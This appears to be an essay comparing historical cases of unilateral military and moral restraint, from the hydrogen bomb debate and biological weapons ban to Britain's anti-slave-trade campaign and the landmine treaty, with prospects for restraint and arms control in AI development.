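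All eight advisers opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because they feared it could become a weapon of genocide and saw a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted Truman to declare the weapon wrong on ethical principles and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

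The advisers recognized that the Soviet Union might build the hydrogen bomb anyway, but argued that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and adapting those bombs for battlefield use. They were proposing to give up one weapon while strengthening the arsenal that would protect the country if the Soviet Union did not follow the American example.

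Supporters of the hydrogen bomb answered that renouncing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Truman agreed and announced his decision on 31 January 1950.

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, later tried to work out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what the other choice would have led to. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested its first, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as it did, and that the United States would then have started its own crash programme. The table gives his dates for each side's first true hydrogen bomb, one whose power had no practical limit.

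| Course of events | First American test | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable result of American restraint | late 1955 or early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible result | late 1955 or early 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought that even in the worst case, the two countries would have reached the same point within months of each other. The United States would have had an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons since 1952, about as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953. In the best case, neither side would have developed the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might have agreed to limit it. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, but that the benefit would have been worth a small risk.

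Russian evidence that appeared after the Cold War supports part of his argument. Goncharov explains in a companion article to *The Race Accelerates* that a Soviet physicist suggested in September 1945 using atomic bombs to set off fusion. *The Race Accelerates* reports that within four days of Truman's directive, Soviet officials met to speed up their own hydrogen bomb, and that the government issued detailed orders on 26 February. The timing looks like a direct response, but orders that detailed probably relied on earlier planning. A *Research note* in the journal *International Security* also finds that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus. An American renunciation probably would not, therefore, have stopped the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

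American restraint might well have delayed the much more powerful Soviet bomb of 1955. After the American test of November 1952, the Soviet security chief Lavrenti Beria demanded "every effort" from his scientists, but they were still pursuing designs that did not work well. Goncharov writes that a second large American explosion, in March 1954, convinced them that an effective design existed, and by April they had found it. Restraint would have deprived them of that knowledge, so it could have slowed the Soviet program even if it persuaded no one. Similarly, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from if American ones released fewer AI models.

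### From the missile gap to the nuclear treaties

The American belief in a missile gap ended in 1961, when photographs from the first spy satellites showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Satellites later made arms control possible, because each side could count the other's missile silos without entering the country. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers and forbade both sides to interfere with the satellites. Inspectors could visit missile sites only from 1988, under a treaty that banned a class of shorter-range missiles.

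Two steps in nuclear arms control began with one side's restraint. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned such tests. In September 1991 the first President Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Kennedy and Bush gave up little, because testing continued underground and the short-range weapons had few targets left by late 1991. Either president could also have reversed his decision if Moscow had not responded. An earlier pause in testing ended that way in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests.

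The treaties came only after each side had enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither had to accept being weaker. The United States later left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on shorter-range missiles in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Even so, the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

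### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Britain had already proposed a treaty banning these weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

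Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was unconditional, but the United States gave up little by it. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also saw that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A strong country could give up biological weapons and be safer if others did the same.

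The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former sites in December 1991.

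Nixon's renunciation therefore failed to reassure the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. He gave up so little that Soviet officials could easily think it was a trick, and neither side could check whether the other was complying. The United States lost little by keeping its promise, however, since its security never depended on having biological weapons too. No government now openly claims a right to these weapons, which is some evidence of a norm, but governments said much the same while the Soviet programme was growing.

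### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade when Parliament abolished the country's part in it in 1807. British ships had carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and slave labour in British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* describes the sixty-year campaign that followed as the most expensive international moral action in modern history.

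Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They also estimate that about 5,000 people died in the campaign, most of them sailors who died of disease off West Africa. The naval patrols, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 percent of income a year. Most of the economic loss was in trade. In the first 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while in competing slave economies it more than tripled.

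Britain's example did not persuade its main competitors. The United States banned the import of slaves in 1808, but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slave traders from using its flag. French and American observers suspected that Britain was searching ships to control the oceans. When one country agreed to let the Royal Navy search its vessels, slave traders switched to another country's flag. Slave ships still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, compared with about 771,000 in the 1790s.

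Force achieved more. Britain began to search Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845. After a short war with Britain in 1850, Brazil enforced its own ban. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez gives more weight to treaties and the international courts that enforced them. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Britain used its power to obtain many of the treaties. But Kaufmann and Pape stress that the law of the sea also protected slave traders for decades.

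Domestic politics had a lot to do with why Britain kept paying to suppress the slave trade. The most committed abolitionists were Protestants outside the established Church, who were willing to pay because they saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that threatened English souls. Their three largest denominations made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s, but elections were close and both main parties needed their support, so the government went along with them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that members voted to keep them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

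Britain also had the world's strongest navy, and giving up the slave trade did not leave it open to invasion, although quarrels over ship searches damaged its relations with France and caused a war scare with the United States in 1841. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against turning the campaign into a legend that justifies using force for good causes. The campaign also has an obvious defect as a model for AI, because Britain enforced it by boarding ships, and neither the United States nor China can forcibly inspect the other's data centres.

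### The landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines go on killing farmers and children long after a war, which gave campaigners a simple case against them. UN talks that required consensus had produced only weak rules, so Canada invited willing governments to sign a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 50 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

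The treaty banning anti-personnel mines had some influence even on countries outside it. The United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, and its forces hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. Most other countries stopped selling them too. But these limits were weakest in wars where mines were most useful. Russia laid huge numbers of them in Ukraine after 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine, which had joined the ban.

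In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a cheap defence against a large army that was free to use mines itself. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so a threatening neighbour did not make withdrawal inevitable. The ban held in most of the world, where states sacrificed little security by keeping it, but several states that had kept it for years left or suspended the treaty once they thought they might need mines.

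### What the comparison supports

| Case | What the first mover would give up | Value in war | Could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday, 1912–14 | A year's new ships, but not its lead | High | Yes | Germany refused |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All its atomic bombs, but last | Very high | Only with inspectors everywhere | The Soviet Union built a bomb |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | One weapon, with a substitute in stock | Very high | Large tests, probably | Truman rejected the idea |
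| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Tests it could move underground | Moderate | Yes | The Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | An unreliable weapon | Low for a nuclear power | No | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated |
| Slave trade, 1807 | Nearly 2 percent of income a year | None | Partly, by searching ships | Rivals resisted for decades, and the ban lasted |
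| Landmines, 1997 | A cheap defensive weapon | High on a threatened border | Mostly | Great powers stayed out, and five states left |

No great power in these cases gave up a weapon it thought decisive and then saw its rival do the same. States restrained themselves first when the weapon was of little use to them, they had a substitute, or the loss was mainly economic. The Soviet Union matched Kennedy's restraint on a limit that required little sacrifice from either side and was easy to check, but it cheated where checking was impossible.

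Being able to verify compliance was not enough to secure an agreement. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships but still failed to agree on limits, because any fixed ratio would have made one of them permanently inferior. The nuclear agreements of 1972 and later were easier to reach partly because the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal.

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Kaufmann and Pape chose the slave trade because it was the most expensive example they could find, so it is weak evidence of what states usually do. People tend to forget a renunciation that no one followed. Successful restraint can also be hard to see, since a weapon nobody builds leaves little history. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and few people now remember that the question arose. South Africa dismantled its six atomic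 bombs around 1990, but the threats on its borders were fading and it had no nuclear rival to influence. The cases are so few, and differ in so many ways, that comparing them cannot separate the effect of cost from that of military value or verification.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Private companies build most frontier AI, while governments ran the nuclear and biological programmes. That makes AI more like the slave trade, in which merchants made the profits and the state had to restrain its own citizens first. Merchants evaded those restraints by sailing under foreign flags. An AI developer facing strict limits could similarly train its models in another country, as Chinese companies did when they rented restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Private industry also made the naval race harder to stop, because shipyards and their workers depended on new orders. A pause in AI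 would likewise hurt chipmakers, electricity suppliers and millions of shareholders.

Because AI has civilian value, states have much more to lose by restraint than they did in 1949. Oppenheimer's committee said then that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen non-military uses, so renouncing it would have deprived nobody of a medicine or a job. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose medicines and jobs. It could reduce the loss by giving up only the most dangerous part, as the Biological Weapons Convention does by banning weapons and allowing vaccines. That works if developers can tell the dangerous part from the rest. The difference between a vaccine and a weapon is often one of purpose, which is why Soviet scientists could hide weapons work in civilian institutes. A general-purpose AI model can serve almost any purpose, so its dangerous uses are also hard to separate from the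 rest.

Rivals can copy AI faster than they copied bombs. The Soviet Union needed four years to follow the first American atomic test and three to follow the first hydrogen bomb, even with the help of spies. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's. A thief can also copy a model's weights, whereas the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium. Advanced chips are the main exception, since they are as hard to make as bomb material was in the 1940s. Fast copying both weakens and strengthens the case for restraint. A country that holds back loses its lead sooner if its rival keeps going, but it gives up less, because the lead would not have lasted long anyway. Holding back also deprives the rival of more, because the rival has fewer successes to learn from.

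The military benefit of superintelligence is uncertain, and past cases do not clearly show how governments will respond to that uncertainty. Doubts about the military value of biological weapons made it easy for Nixon to give them up. Similar uncertainty about the hydrogen bomb had frightened Truman's advisers into supporting its development, because the possible advantage was so large. The 1949 argument that existing weapons were enough may also apply to AI. If Fearon is right that AI will not let one nuclear power safely disarm another, a state without superintelligence would still have its nuclear deterrent, just as the United States would still have had its atomic bombs without the hydrogen bomb. A government that disagrees with Fearon could not rely on its deterrent as a substitute for superintelligence.

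AI may also harm the country that develops it, which ought to encourage restraint. Fallout from the American nuclear test of March 1954 fell on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the public alarm that followed contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty banned tests whose fallout reached people everywhere, including in the countries doing the testing. At Sverdlovsk, the Soviet biological weapons programme killed Soviet citizens, but the government hid the cause and continued the programme. An accident is more likely to lead to restraint if outsiders can see it and the public can put pressure on the government, which is an argument for requiring companies to report AI incidents publicly.

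### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Many scholars think nuclear weapons are the wrong model for AI. Scharre prefers to compare AI with electricity, which no treaty could have limited to peaceful uses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. A reactor can produce power or bomb material, but few government ministries or businesses need one.

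Defenders of the nuclear comparison usually apply it to one part of AI, such as the chips that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to track like uranium, or the superintelligence projects that Katzke and Futerman want to ban. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in 2019 that nuclear history is useful for military AI in particular. He thought it showed that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control, and that complex military systems will have accidents even when humans are nominally in charge.

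The critics have the better argument about AI as a whole, but the defenders are more persuasive about the largest training projects, as long as those projects need scarce chips and huge buildings. Even for those projects, the nuclear comparison is incomplete, because an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but nobody has an equally reliable test of how dangerous a model is.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments could pay more for approved systems and keep other suppliers out of profitable markets. The proposal accounts for private developers, which the nuclear comparison leaves out. It would still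 need Chinese companies as members, and armed forces would have to accept marks that could help an enemy identify their systems.

Nuclear history also offers a precedent for cooperation that does not require either rival to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together while both were still adding to their own arsenals, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Fearon thinks the main danger from AGI may be that it helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China could cooperate against that danger without much trust, for example by keeping the most dangerous models from being released publicly. However, AI models would be harder to control than the uranium and plutonium covered by the treaty, because a model cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it.
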